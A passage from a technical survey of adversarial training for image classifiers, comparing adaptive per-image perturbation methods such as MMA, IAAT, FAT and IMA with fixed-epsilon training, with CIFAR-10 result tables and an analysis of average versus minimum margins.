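where $y_i$ puts all the probability on the true class, $u_i$ is a random set of class probabilities and c is 10. At a size of 0.01, the random part has a weight of 10%. At the cap it has 31%, which leaves the true class with a target of about 72% on average. (The pseudocode prints the weight 1 − cε for both terms, which must be a slip, since the probabilities would no longer sum to one.)

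Cheng and colleagues report that a Wide ResNet reached 93.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 73.4% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. But robust accuracy dropped to 61.9% when they replaced the attack's cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is based on the logit margin. An image whose margin in input space exceeds 8/255 survives both attacks, so at least 11.5% of the test images survived PGD without being robust.

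Cheng and colleagues noticed this weakness of label smoothing and added a term like Carlini and Wagner's loss to the training objective. Accuracy then rose to 71.7% against an attack using that loss, and was 73.2% against PGD. Both attacks, however, use the kinds of loss that the network was trained on. Running PGD for up to 500 steps lowered the accuracy of a CAT-trained VGG-16 by only about 2 points, but adding steps on the same loss is a weak test of robustness to other attacks. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists CAT's 73.38% directly below MMA training's 47.18%, which came from a 100-step attack, and a reader could easily mistake the gap for a difference in robustness.

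The results also provide little support for adaptive sizes. On VGG-16, neither adaptive sizes nor label smoothing improved robust accuracy much unless the two were combined.

### Stopping PGD early

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, adapt the perturbation without storing anything. Their friendly adversarial training (FAT) runs PGD from the clean image and stops it τ steps after the network first makes a mistake. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) writes the rule as a formula. With K for the maximum number of steps, the number of steps for image i is

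$$t_i=\min\{\text{first misclassified step}+\tau,\;K\}.$$

Suppose epsilon is 8/255, τ = 1, and PGD can take up to ten steps of 0.8/255. If PGD first fools the network at the third step, it takes one more step and stops, so no pixel value has changed by more than 3.2/255. If it never fools the network, it takes all ten steps and can change pixel values by up to 8/255. FAT therefore takes less computation than fixed-epsilon training, especially early on, when most attacks succeed quickly.

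The purpose is to avoid training on images that PGD has pushed far into another class's region. Zhang and colleagues plotted the outputs of a hidden layer for two CIFAR-10 classes and found that full PGD mixed the two classes thoroughly, while early stopping kept them mostly apart.

On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained by FAT at 8/255 reached 89.3% clean accuracy and 46.1% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' method gave 87.3% and 45.8%. FAT also works with a larger training epsilon. At 16/255 it reached 87.0% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy, whereas standard training of a smaller network broke down above about 15/255. The gain was smaller under Carlini and Wagner's loss, at 48.7% against 46.8%.

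The choice of τ matters for any method that trains at the boundary. With τ = 0, PGD stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, and the networks had the highest clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy. Robustness improved as τ rose to about 2 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. In these experiments, training slightly past the boundary gave better robustness than training at the first misclassified point. The first misclassified point isn't necessarily the nearest one, so this result doesn't contradict the margin gradient.

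### Letting the stored size grow

*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method closer to MMA training. The method stores a perturbation size for each image, starting with a small value. After every epoch, PGD attacks the image at that size. If the attack never causes a misclassification, the size grows by a fixed step, for example 0.03 in L2 on CIFAR-10. If it does, the method locates the decision boundary with ten bisection steps between the last correctly classified point and the first misclassified one. The new size is the average of the old size and the image's distance to that boundary.

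Suppose an image has a stored size of 1.02 and a margin of 1. The size shrinks to 1.01, then to 1.005, and stays slightly above the margin, so PGD can keep finding the boundary. The network trains on the boundary point PGD finds and on the clean image. In the published pseudocode, an image contributes no perturbed version when PGD fails to find the boundary. Unlike MMA training, IMA doesn't search beyond the stored size, so it can't jump to a distant boundary point in one step.

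The paper argues that the perturbation sizes reach an equilibrium. As the regions around two images of different classes grow, they eventually meet, a boundary forms between them, and the shrinking rule stops both regions from growing. The combined cross-entropy of the two classes at that boundary is lowest when they have equal probability there, so training does not push the boundary away from that point. This holds only if the boundary points found from the two sides have the same distribution, which is a strong assumption for images with thousands of pixel values.

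The CIFAR-10 experiments used L2 and a 100-step PGD attack, run once with each of two losses.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IMA | 88.2% | 39.8% |
| DDN | 89.1% | 39.0% |
| MMA, d_max = 1 | 88.0% | 37.8% |
| MMA, d_max = 2 | 84.2% | 46.1% |
| FAT | 87.1% | 15.9% |
| Fixed epsilon of 0.5 | 89.1% | 33.2% |
| Fixed epsilon of 1.0 | 83.3% | 46.1% |

The paper's claim that IMA outperforms MMA training depends on comparing it with MMA training at a d_max of 1. With a d_max of 2, MMA training is 6 points more robust at 1.0 and 4 points less accurate on clean images. IMA changes less with its cap. Raising the cap from 1 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 89.4% to 88.1% and raised robust accuracy at 1.0 from 37.1% to 41.1%. This makes IMA easier to tune, but it also limits how much robustness a user can gain by raising the cap. Fixed-epsilon training at 1.0 is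 clearly more robust than IMA at that size.

The comparison with training at a fixed epsilon of 0.5 is better evidence for adapting the size. DDN training has the same clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 1.0 is almost 6 points higher. FAT does very badly here, perhaps because its settings came from L-infinity training.

The stored sizes can also help choose a fixed epsilon. On a set of lung CT scans, most of IMA's estimated margins were just above 10 in L2. Training with epsilon fixed at 10 then gave 93.5% clean accuracy and 53.5% robust accuracy at 10, compared with 91.3% and 57.0% for IMA. These differences are small for a test set of only 400 scans. *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs* (2022) uses stored margins for segmentation and detection in medical images.

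### Setting the size by a formula

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, skip the trial attack and compute each size from the network's output on the clean image:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha m_i},\qquad m_i=p_y-\max_{j\ne y}p_j .$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability the network assigns to class j, so $m_i$ ranges from −1 to 1. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they set α to 0.58.

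| Probability of the true class | Highest other probability | Training size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 13.6/255 |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 8.2/255 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 6.3/255 |

A second version replaces $m_i$ with a measure of how far the true class's probability is from those of all the other classes. This measure is never negative, so no perturbation size falls below 8/255.

MMA training and IAAT also give larger perturbations to images far from the boundary, but they are designed not to go past it. The formula has no such limit because it depends on the network's confidence, which isn't a distance between inputs. An image that the network classifies confidently would get a perturbation of more than 13/255 even if its margin were only 3/255. According to Ding and colleagues' theorem, training that far beyond the boundary raises only an upper bound on the margin.

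Fakorede and colleagues justify the larger sizes by a different goal, which is for every attack to raise the loss substantially. They argue that a fixed epsilon raises it less for images the network already classifies confidently. Their proof treats the loss as linear around each image and assumes that a higher loss always comes with a steeper slope. The second assumption does not hold in general, since an image with a higher loss can have a smaller slope if the soft loss is flat there.

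The method still outperformed standard adversarial training. It uses a fixed perturbation size of 4/255 for the first 80 epochs and the formula for the last 30. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet's clean accuracy rose from 86.2% with standard adversarial training to 86.8%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 51.9% to 54.2% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks commonly used for testing. Without the initial 4/255 phase, robust accuracy was still 53.9%, but clean accuracy fell to 84.4%.

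Two things weaken this result. Fakorede and colleagues chose α partly by its AutoAttack accuracy, which favours their method. Most training images also end up with sizes above 8/255, so part of the gain may come from a larger average size. In the IMA experiments, raising a fixed L2 epsilon from 0.5 to 1.0 increased robust accuracy at 0.5 from 65.6% to 66.7% but lowered clean accuracy by 6 points. The right comparison would be a fixed epsilon equal to the formula's average, with the same first phase.

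Similar rules have since appeared in fast adversarial training, which saves time by attacking with very few gradient steps. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the network's confidence, assigns them perturbation sizes from 4/255 to 12/255 according to rank, and adjusts the labels too. *SORA* keeps one epsilon for every image and adapts the attack's step size instead. The step size can matter just as much at large epsilons. With training at 16/255, *SORA*'s network had 27.1% robust accuracy against 10-step PGD, while one competing fast method ended at 0%. A simpler method reached 29.2%, but its clean accuracy was 6 points lower than *SORA*'s.

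### The feedback risk

When an image is easy to attack, IAAT lowers its perturbation size, which also means that training does less to make the network robust on that image. The hard image from the earlier table had settled at a size of 4.96/255 with a margin of 5/255. Suppose training on other images reduces the margin to 4.5/255. PGD now succeeds at the stored size, so the size falls for three epochs, to 4.39/255. It will rise again only when PGD fails at a size 1.9/255 larger, which requires a margin of about 6.3/255. Until then, even a perfect attack followed by a successful training step guarantees only that the margin stays above 4.39/255.

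This doesn't make decline inevitable. A training point just inside the boundary gives a strong cross-entropy gradient, because the network is barely right there, and reducing the loss at that point will often push the boundary out. Training the same image at 8/255 isn't guaranteed to push the boundary out either, since the attack goes past it. On CIFAR-10, the average size under IAAT rose from 8/255 to 11/255, so the sizes for most images can't have kept shrinking.

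For the others, the warm-up experiments are the most worrying evidence. Balaji and colleagues introduced the warm-up because an untrained network guesses at random, so nearly every attack succeeds and the perturbation sizes shrink. When they left it out for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 68.8% to 75.5% but robust accuracy fell from 24.4% to 13.7%. We would expect both changes if many images got stuck at small sizes. But with the published settings a size can fall by at most 1.9/255 in ten epochs, so early shrinkage alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop in robust accuracy.

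On ImageNet, Balaji and colleagues also set a minimum perturbation size of 4/255. A ResNet-50 trained with IAAT still had only 22.7% robust accuracy at 16/255, compared with 35.8% for fixed-epsilon training at that value. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 62.7% compared with 51.0%. Whether IAAT is the better choice depends on why some images have small perturbation sizes. Balaji and colleagues show a few that look ambiguous to a person, and a small size is right for those. We can't tell from these examples how many of the others are clear images that the network could have learned to classify robustly.

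The other trial-based methods are less vulnerable to this problem. CAT never lowers a stored size and always attacks at η above it, so even an image whose stored size stays at zero is trained on perturbations of about 1.3/255. FAT doesn't store sizes, so a bad epoch doesn't affect the next attack. IMA keeps its stored size slightly above the distance it last found. All three still give the smallest perturbations to the images that are easiest to attack.

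Giving small perturbations to images near the boundary fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' own theory. Their bound on test error depends on the average of one divided by the margin, where the margin also counts changes to the network's output. An image with a margin of 0.5 adds ten times as much to that average as an image with a margin of 5, and they conclude that images near the boundary need large enough margins. They still give these images small perturbations because, they argue, a network trained with a large epsilon will fail to learn them at all. Both effects are plausible, and the theory doesn't show which is larger.

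Some methods assign larger perturbations to the disadvantaged group. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) study data sets in which a few classes have most of the images, and use larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes. A larger size moves the boundary away from the rare class and towards the common one. They analyse a linear classifier whose inputs have strong features, which the attacker usually can't reverse, and weak features, which the attacker can. Training with any perturbation size between the typical strengths of the weak and strong features shifts weight towards the strong ones, so the size can vary by class within that range without losing this benefit. They report consistent gains in robustness and in balance between classes. This is the most principled of the recent schemes, but it addresses only rare classes, and common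 classes can also contain images that are easy to attack.

### Adaptive training and the cost of recourse

Outside image classification, a large margin can be a disadvantage. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the applicant may want to know the smallest change that would lead to approval, which researchers call recourse. Adversarial training makes the model's decisions less sensitive to changes in the input, so it tends to make the required change larger. With perfect training at a fixed epsilon, the required change is always at least epsilon.

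In *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023) tested whether adaptive sizes avoid this. They trained seven small networks on each of three data sets, one on income and two on credit. Of the seven, one used ordinary training, one used IAAT, one used MMA training, and four used fixed epsilons from 0.05 to 0.2. They then searched for recourse in three ways for 1,000 people whom each network had rejected, and measured its cost as L2 distance.

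Recourse took less effort with both adaptive methods than with fixed-epsilon training, and the suggested changes brought people closer to real members of the approved group. With MMA training, recourse took almost the same effort as with ordinary training. Fixed-epsilon networks were more robust up to their training epsilon but lost accuracy faster beyond it.

Hardy and colleagues call the MMA result unintuitive, since those networks were also more robust than the ordinary ones. Part of the explanation may be that recourse cost and margin are nearly the same quantity. For applicants whom the network correctly rejects, the smallest change that would reverse the decision is as large as the margin, so substantially enlarging their margins would also raise their recourse cost. Hardy and colleagues also found that distances to the boundary under MMA training closely matched those under ordinary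 training. The recourse cost was therefore probably low because MMA training, run with its default settings, had moved the boundary very little for these applicants.

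## Results across perturbation sizes in the original experiments

On images, MMA training moves the decision boundary a long way. It is less clear whether, and at which perturbation sizes, it does so better than fixed-epsilon training. Ding and colleagues tested this by measuring every network's robust accuracy at several epsilons.

### The test and its two averages

The CIFAR-10 experiments used eight L-infinity perturbation sizes, from 4/255 to 32/255, and five L2 sizes, from 0.5 to 2.5. Each network was tested against PGD attacks on its own gradients (white-box attacks) and adversarial examples made on all the other networks in the comparison (transfer attacks). An image counts as robust only if every attack fails. In the L-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, each image faced 320 attacks.

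Against white-box attacks alone, MMA-32, the network trained with a d_max of 32/255, had a robust accuracy of 50.2% at 8/255 and 30.0% at 16/255. Adding the transfer attacks lowered these figures to 47.2% and 18.9%. PGD on the network's own gradients had therefore missed many successful perturbations. The combined test probably missed some too, and AutoAttack later found more.

Ding and colleagues summarise each network by its mean robust accuracy over the eight perturbation sizes and by a second average that includes clean accuracy as a ninth value.

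In the table, PGD-8 and PGD-16 are networks trained with epsilon fixed at 8/255 and 16/255. PGDLS-16 is the same as PGD-16 except that epsilon grows linearly from zero over 50 epochs. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average without clean | Average with clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-8 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 20.0 | 27.3 |
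| PGD-16 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 23.2 | 28.3 |
| PGDLS-16 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 47.0 | 33.6 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 28.4 |
| MMA-12 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 19.2 | 26.9 |
| MMA-32 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 22.5 | 29.4 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 23.6 | 30.5 |

### MMA training against fixed-epsilon training

MMA-32's clean accuracy is 15.5 points higher than PGD-16's. Their robustness curves cross at a perturbation size of about 9/255, and PGD-16 is more robust at every larger size tested. Which network has the better average accuracy depends on whether the average includes clean accuracy.

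The comparison with PGD-8 is more favourable to MMA training. The two networks have the same architecture and nearly the same clean accuracy, and they are about equally robust at 8/255. MMA-32 is 3 points worse at 4/255 but 5 points better at 12/255 and almost 7 points better at 16/255. PGD-8 was trained for 8/255, and its accuracy drops quickly at larger sizes.

Differences of about one point are too small to interpret here. Ding and colleagues trained MMA-32 twice with different random seeds and measured 47.18% and 45.95% at 8/255. The results for PGD-8, PGD-16 and PGDLS-16 all lie between those two values, so the test can't rank the four methods at this epsilon, the most commonly reported one. Two runs are too few to estimate the usual spread, but *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) reports standard deviations of at most 0.7 points in robust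 error at 8/255 across repeats of its own CIFAR-10 experiments, so a gap of five points is unlikely to be noise.

Ding and colleagues also combined fixed-epsilon networks trained at different epsilons into ensembles that classify by majority vote. An ensemble of PGD networks had a clean accuracy of 87.4% and matched MMA-32 at 8/255, but was 4 points worse at 16/255. An ensemble of PGDLS networks was slightly ahead of MMA-32 on both averages, at 23.6% and 29.5%, but its clean accuracy was only 76.7%. So one MMA network does roughly as well as an ensemble of fixed-epsilon networks, and it takes less computation to train and run.

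### The TRADES comparison

The highest score at 8/255, by almost six points, belongs to a method with a fixed epsilon. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced TRADES, which trains a network to classify the clean image correctly and to give nearly the same output for the perturbed one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

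The attacker in the second term tries to change the network's output, regardless of the true label. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping the output stable. The network Ding and colleagues tested was trained with 1/λ = 6 and an L-infinity epsilon of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255.

The TRADES network was also much larger. It is a Wide ResNet with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, while the MMA and PGD networks have 28 layers and a width factor of 4. The number of weights in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so the TRADES network has about eight times as many weights. Larger networks usually do better in adversarial training.

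The TRADES paper also reports results for a smaller network, ResNet-18. With 1/λ = 3, the network had a clean accuracy of 83.8% and a robust accuracy of 49.7% against 20 steps of white-box PGD at 0.031. With 1/λ = 2, it had 85.2% and 48.2%. MMA-32's clean accuracy lies between these two, and its white-box robust accuracy of 50.2% is slightly higher than both, even though it was tested against a longer attack. The two groups trained and tested differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that much of the six-point gap comes from network size.

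The lead is largest at small perturbations. It shrinks to 1.5 points at 12/255, and at 16/255 MMA-32 is slightly ahead even though it is the smaller network.

### Why training at a large epsilon fails

Training with epsilon fixed at 24/255 collapsed, but increasing epsilon gradually to that value prevented this. PGDLS-24, which was trained with the gradual increase, had a robust accuracy of 41.1% at 8/255 and 9.7% at 24/255, where MMA-32 had 4.8%. The gradual increase made little difference at small epsilons, since PGD-8 and PGDLS-8 were within half a point of each other at 8/255.

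Ding and colleagues' theorem predicts trouble when epsilon exceeds the margin, but later experiments point to a simpler problem: the network never gets away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, above some epsilon, the best weights are all zero. The linear example from earlier sections illustrates why. With x = (2, 1), b = 0 and an L-infinity epsilon of 2, the lowest score an attacker can reach is

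$$2w_1+w_2-2\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big),$$

which is never above zero. For w = (3, 4) it is −4, and halving w raises it to −2. Training therefore shrinks the weights towards zero, where the classifier gives every input the same score. With an epsilon of 1, the lowest score for w = (3, 4) is 3, so the classifier has something to gain from non-zero weights.

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, but Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in them. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a large epsilon gave small gradients and the weights barely moved. In narrow networks, a whole layer could end up outputting zero for every training image. The network's output then no longer depends on the image, and no gradient passes back through the layer to make it active again.

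Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) tried a different fix in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*. They took a CIFAR-10 network already adversarially trained at 8/255 and trained it for five more epochs at 32/255. It reached 33% clean accuracy, with 28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 16% at 32/255. Starting from a network with ordinary training didn't work.

This result helps to separate the two explanations. A comparable network trained only at 8/255 had just 1% robust accuracy at 32/255, so the new epsilon exceeded nearly all the margins from the first step. The theorem gives no guarantee in that situation, yet training made progress. Good starting weights seem to have mattered more than keeping epsilon below the margin. (A network with 33% clean accuracy is of little practical use, of course.)

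A gradual schedule doesn't always work either. Shaeiri and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10 that started from zero, and all either gave poor robust accuracy or overfitted. Liu and colleagues, however, reduced a ResNet-18's robust error under 100-step PGD from 55.0% to 53.4% by increasing epsilon linearly to 8/255. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes a method that raises epsilon from 12/255 to 16/255 in the last quarter of training.

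### When one schedule for all images is enough

MMA training has a built-in gradual schedule, since its perturbations start small and lengthen as the margins grow. Unlike PGDLS, it gives each image its own perturbation size. This brought no benefit on MNIST in L-infinity. PGDLS with a final epsilon of 0.45 had a clean accuracy of 98.9% and a robust accuracy of 87.3% at 0.4, while MMA training with a d_max of 0.45 had 99.0% and 85.2%.

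On CIFAR-10, by contrast, PGDLS-24's clean accuracy was 26 points lower than MMA-32's. The datasets probably differ because almost every MNIST digit can have a margin near 0.4, so a single large epsilon suits them all, while many CIFAR-10 images can't reach a margin near 24/255 with a network of this size. If so, adapting epsilon to each image helps only when achievable margins vary a lot.

MNIST results at such large epsilons need careful checking. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a network at epsilon 0.5 that appeared to have 80% robust accuracy at that epsilon. Its true robust accuracy cannot be that high, because an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every image the same grey. PGD with more, smaller steps reduced the measured accuracy to 30%, and a variant using the raw gradient instead of its sign reduced it to between 14% and 20%. Their network trained at 0.4 withstood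 the same attacks, which gives some reassurance about results at that epsilon.

### L2 results and the DDN network

Under the L2 norm, Ding and colleagues compared their own PGD and MMA networks with the downloaded DDN network. The last column below is the area under each robustness curve from 0 to 2.5, calculated by joining the points in the other columns with straight lines. The other figures are percentages.

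| Training | Clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-0.5 | 89.1 | 65.6 | 33.2 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.79 |
| PGD-1.0 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 46.1 | 26.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| PGD-2.0 | 71.1 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 35.3 | 23.2 | 13.6 | 1.04 |
| DDN | 89.1 | 66.5 | 39.0 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| MMA-1.0 | 88.0 | 66.2 | 37.8 | 15.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| MMA-2.0 | 84.2 | 65.9 | 45.7 | 27.4 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.99 |
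| MMA-3.0 | 82.1 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 8.7 | 1.02 |

The DDN, MMA-1.0 and MMA-2.0 networks and the two PGD networks trained at 0.5 and 1.0 score within about a point of each other at an L2 epsilon of 0.5, the usual size for CIFAR-10. A benchmark at that size alone would not distinguish them.

At a perturbation size of 1.0, the DDN network's robust accuracy is 7 points below that of PGD-1.0, whose training epsilon equals the cap used in DDN training. Rony and colleagues had reported a 15.5-point lead for the DDN network at the same size, but they compared it with a network from Mądry's group that was very probably trained in L-infinity. The lead came from this weak baseline, since their figure of 39.9% for the DDN network is close to the 39.0% that Ding and colleagues found.

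DDN training keeps clean accuracy almost 6 points higher than PGD-1.0. Its advantage over PGD-0.5, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence for minimum-norm training because the DDN network is two and a half times as wide, with roughly six times as many weights. However, MMA-1.0 has the same architecture as PGD-0.5 and is 4.5 points more robust at perturbation size 1.0, with clean accuracy only about one point lower. Some of the DDN network's advantage therefore probably comes from minimum-norm training rather than network size.

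A better-chosen fixed epsilon removes most of this benefit. PGD-1.0 and MMA-2.0 differ by no more than about 2 points at every perturbation size, with MMA-2.0 slightly ahead on clean images and at sizes of 1.5 and above.

### Checking the average margin

The area under a robustness curve should equal the average margin, and Ding and colleagues' data allow a check. For MMA-1.0, the points are 0.5 apart, so the area is

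$$0.5\times\Big(\frac{0.880}{2}+0.662+0.378+0.156+0.047+\frac{0.010}{2}\Big)\approx 0.84 .$$

They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on this network and found an average distance of 0.85. The area comes from attacks at fixed epsilons and the average distance from a minimum-norm attack, so their agreement is reassuring. It also indicates that the average counts misclassified images as zero, since leaving them out would raise it to about 0.96. For the DDN network, the area is 0.86, and Rony and colleagues measured the same mean distance with their own set of attacks.

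By this measure, MMA training doesn't produce the largest average margin, even though it was designed to enlarge margins. PGD-2.0 has an area of 1.04 and MMA-3.0 has an area of 1.02. The true difference is larger because the test stops at 2.5, where more of PGD-2.0's images are still robust. The same calculation in L-infinity gives 8.9/255 for MMA-32, 8.8/255 for PGD-16 and 9.3/255 for the larger TRADES network.

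MMA training achieves an average margin similar to that of PGD training, with fewer errors on clean images. MMA-3.0 classifies 82% of clean images correctly and PGD-2.0 only 71%, so PGD-2.0's average comes from larger margins on fewer images.

### How much the choice of d_max matters

Ding and colleagues argue that MMA training is insensitive to d_max, which makes it suitable when the attack size is unknown. The clean accuracy results support the claim of insensitivity. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising a fixed epsilon from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. Even when epsilon grew gradually during training, raising its final value from 8/255 to 24/255 lowered clean accuracy by 27 points.

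This is probably because a large d_max rarely affects training. Only 0.8% of test images are robust at 32/255 under MMA-32, so nearly every correctly classified image already has a margin below the threshold, and raising it would change little. A threshold of 12/255 does restrict training, since 24% of MMA-12's test images have estimated margins above it. Setting d_max too low therefore reduces robust accuracy at 16/255, which is 11.5% for MMA-12 and 18.9% for MMA-32.

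Someone who expects attacks at 24/255 can train PGDLS at that size and accept lower clean accuracy. Because of the same insensitivity, raising d_max beyond 32/255 probably won't give the same robustness.

When the attack size is unknown, the best training method depends on how often attacks happen. If every input is attacked, with all sizes from 0 to 32/255 equally likely, the expected accuracy is the area under the accuracy curve divided by 32/255. MMA-32 and PGD-16 then perform about the same, at 27.7% and 27.4%. If half of the inputs are clean, the expected accuracies are 56.6% for MMA-12, 56.0% for MMA-32, 55.2% for PGD-8 and 48.1% for PGD-16. In that case, a poor choice of d_max lowers accuracy by less than a point, compared with about seven points for a poor choice of fixed epsilon. However, PGD-8, which uses the usual epsilon of 8/255, is only 1.4 points below MMA-12.

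## What happens to the examples nearest the boundary

An attacker with a small perturbation budget can fool a network only on images with small margins. MMA training aims to increase the average margin, which can rise even while the smallest margins shrink. Its hinge loss gives no extra weight to the images closest to the decision boundary.

### The average and the minimum margin

The support vector machine has the largest possible minimum margin. Ding and colleagues compare its objective with their own for a classifier that gets every training image right. Leaving out d_max, the two are

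$$\text{SVM: }\;\max_\theta\,\min_i\, d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\qquad\qquad \text{MMA: }\;\max_\theta\,\sum_i d_\theta(x_i,y_i).$$

The average margin is the area under the robustness curve, while the minimum margin is the epsilon at which the curve first drops below 100%. Ding and colleagues point out that their margin gradient would also work for the minimum, but leave that to future work. The minimum is a poor target for a network that makes mistakes, since a single misclassified image sets it to zero.

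A linear classifier shows how the two objectives conflict. Let the boundary pass through the origin and let each label y be 1 or −1. If every image is on the correct side, the average L2 margin is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{y_i\,w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{w\cdot m}{\|w\|_2},\qquad m=\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i .$$

The average margin is largest when w points along m, which depends on all the images equally, whereas the minimum margin depends only on the images nearest the boundary. For example, a positive image at (0, 1) and a negative image at (−4, −3) give m = (2, 2).

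| Weights | Margin of (0, 1) | Margin of (−4, −3) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), best for the average | 0.71 | 4.95 | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1), best for the minimum | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Turning the boundary from the second position to the first raises the average by 0.83 and lowers the smaller margin by 0.29.

Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same conflict in real data. They trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to distinguish the zeros in MNIST from the ones, which a straight boundary can separate perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and Srebro had proved that, for such data, gradient descent with a small enough step eventually turns the boundary to where a support vector machine would put it. The minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, but the average margin dropped sharply in the first few epochs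 and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. Most images ended up closer to the boundary than they were early in training, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier became harder to see.

The logistic loss explains much of this. If the weights start at zero, every image counts equally in the first step, which therefore points exactly along m, the best direction for the average. As the weights grow, the influence of a correctly classified image falls roughly as $e^{-s}$, where s is its score. An image with a score of 10 then counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, so the nearest images come to determine where the boundary goes. In the example above, training would start in the direction (1, 1) and turn towards (0, 1).

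Wu and Yu report the same pattern for three kinds of classifier on CIFAR-10, but that evidence is weaker. They had to estimate the distances, and their minimum counts a misclassified image's distance as negative, while their average ignores the sign. Logistic regression can't classify all of CIFAR-10 correctly, so its minimum is negative. If every distance to the boundary halved, the average would halve too, and a minimum of −0.4 would rise to −0.2. Both curves would move as Wu and Yu describe, even though no image would be farther from the boundary. The MNIST result doesn't have this problem because the classifier made no training errors.

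They note that the two quantities need not conflict on a highly symmetric data set. The paper on a later method, *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022), also describes a falling average margin in ordinary training. In adversarial training the decline is milder and starts later.

### Two ways of scoring the same change

Wu and Yu's classifier had a larger minimum margin but a smaller average margin. A method that rewards the average can increase it while shrinking the minimum. For example, if a training step changes the margins of two images from 0.1 and 1.0 to 0.02 and 1.2, the average rises from 0.55 to 0.61, but the first image ends up almost on the boundary.

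| | Margins | Sum of margins | Sum of exp(−3R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.1 and 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.74 + 0.05 = 0.79 |
| After | 0.02 and 1.2 | 1.22 | 0.94 + 0.03 = 0.97 |

The step increases the sum of the margins, so it improves an objective that maximises that sum. But it also increases the loss in the last column, where R is the margin, so it is a step backwards for an objective that minimises that loss. Xu and colleagues recommend a loss of this shape, which falls as the margin grows and falls most steeply where the margin is small, and they use one in their training method, DyART. No increase in the second image's margin could offset the decrease in the first's. Moving the second image infinitely far from the boundary would lower the loss by only 0.05, while the first image's smaller margin adds 0.20.

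This protection depends on the scale of the margins. If all four margins were ten times smaller, the step would lower the sum of exp(−3R) from 1.711 to 1.692 instead of raising it, because the curve is nearly straight over such short distances. L-infinity margins on CIFAR-10 are about that small (8/255 is 0.031), so a convex cost function needs a constant much larger than 3 to give small margins clear priority.

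MMA's hinge also gives some protection, because increasing a margin beyond d_max doesn't lower the loss any further. In the example, the step raises the hinge loss from 0.90 to 0.98 when d_max is 1, but lowers it from 4.90 to 4.78 when d_max is 3. The step lowers the loss whenever d_max exceeds 1.08. A larger d_max should therefore make MMA training more likely to shrink small margins in order to enlarge others, though this is at most a tendency, because the loss MMA uses in practice only approximates the hinge. Wu and Yu put a similar cap on the margin in their training objective, to stop a few distant images from dominating it.

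### Margins at the end of training

Ding and colleagues argue that fixed-epsilon training is the method that neglects small margins. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks under the L2 norm: PGD-2.5, with epsilon fixed at 2.5, and MMA-3.0, with a d_max of 3. After every epoch, they used 1,000 steps of DDN to measure the margins of 500 randomly chosen training images.

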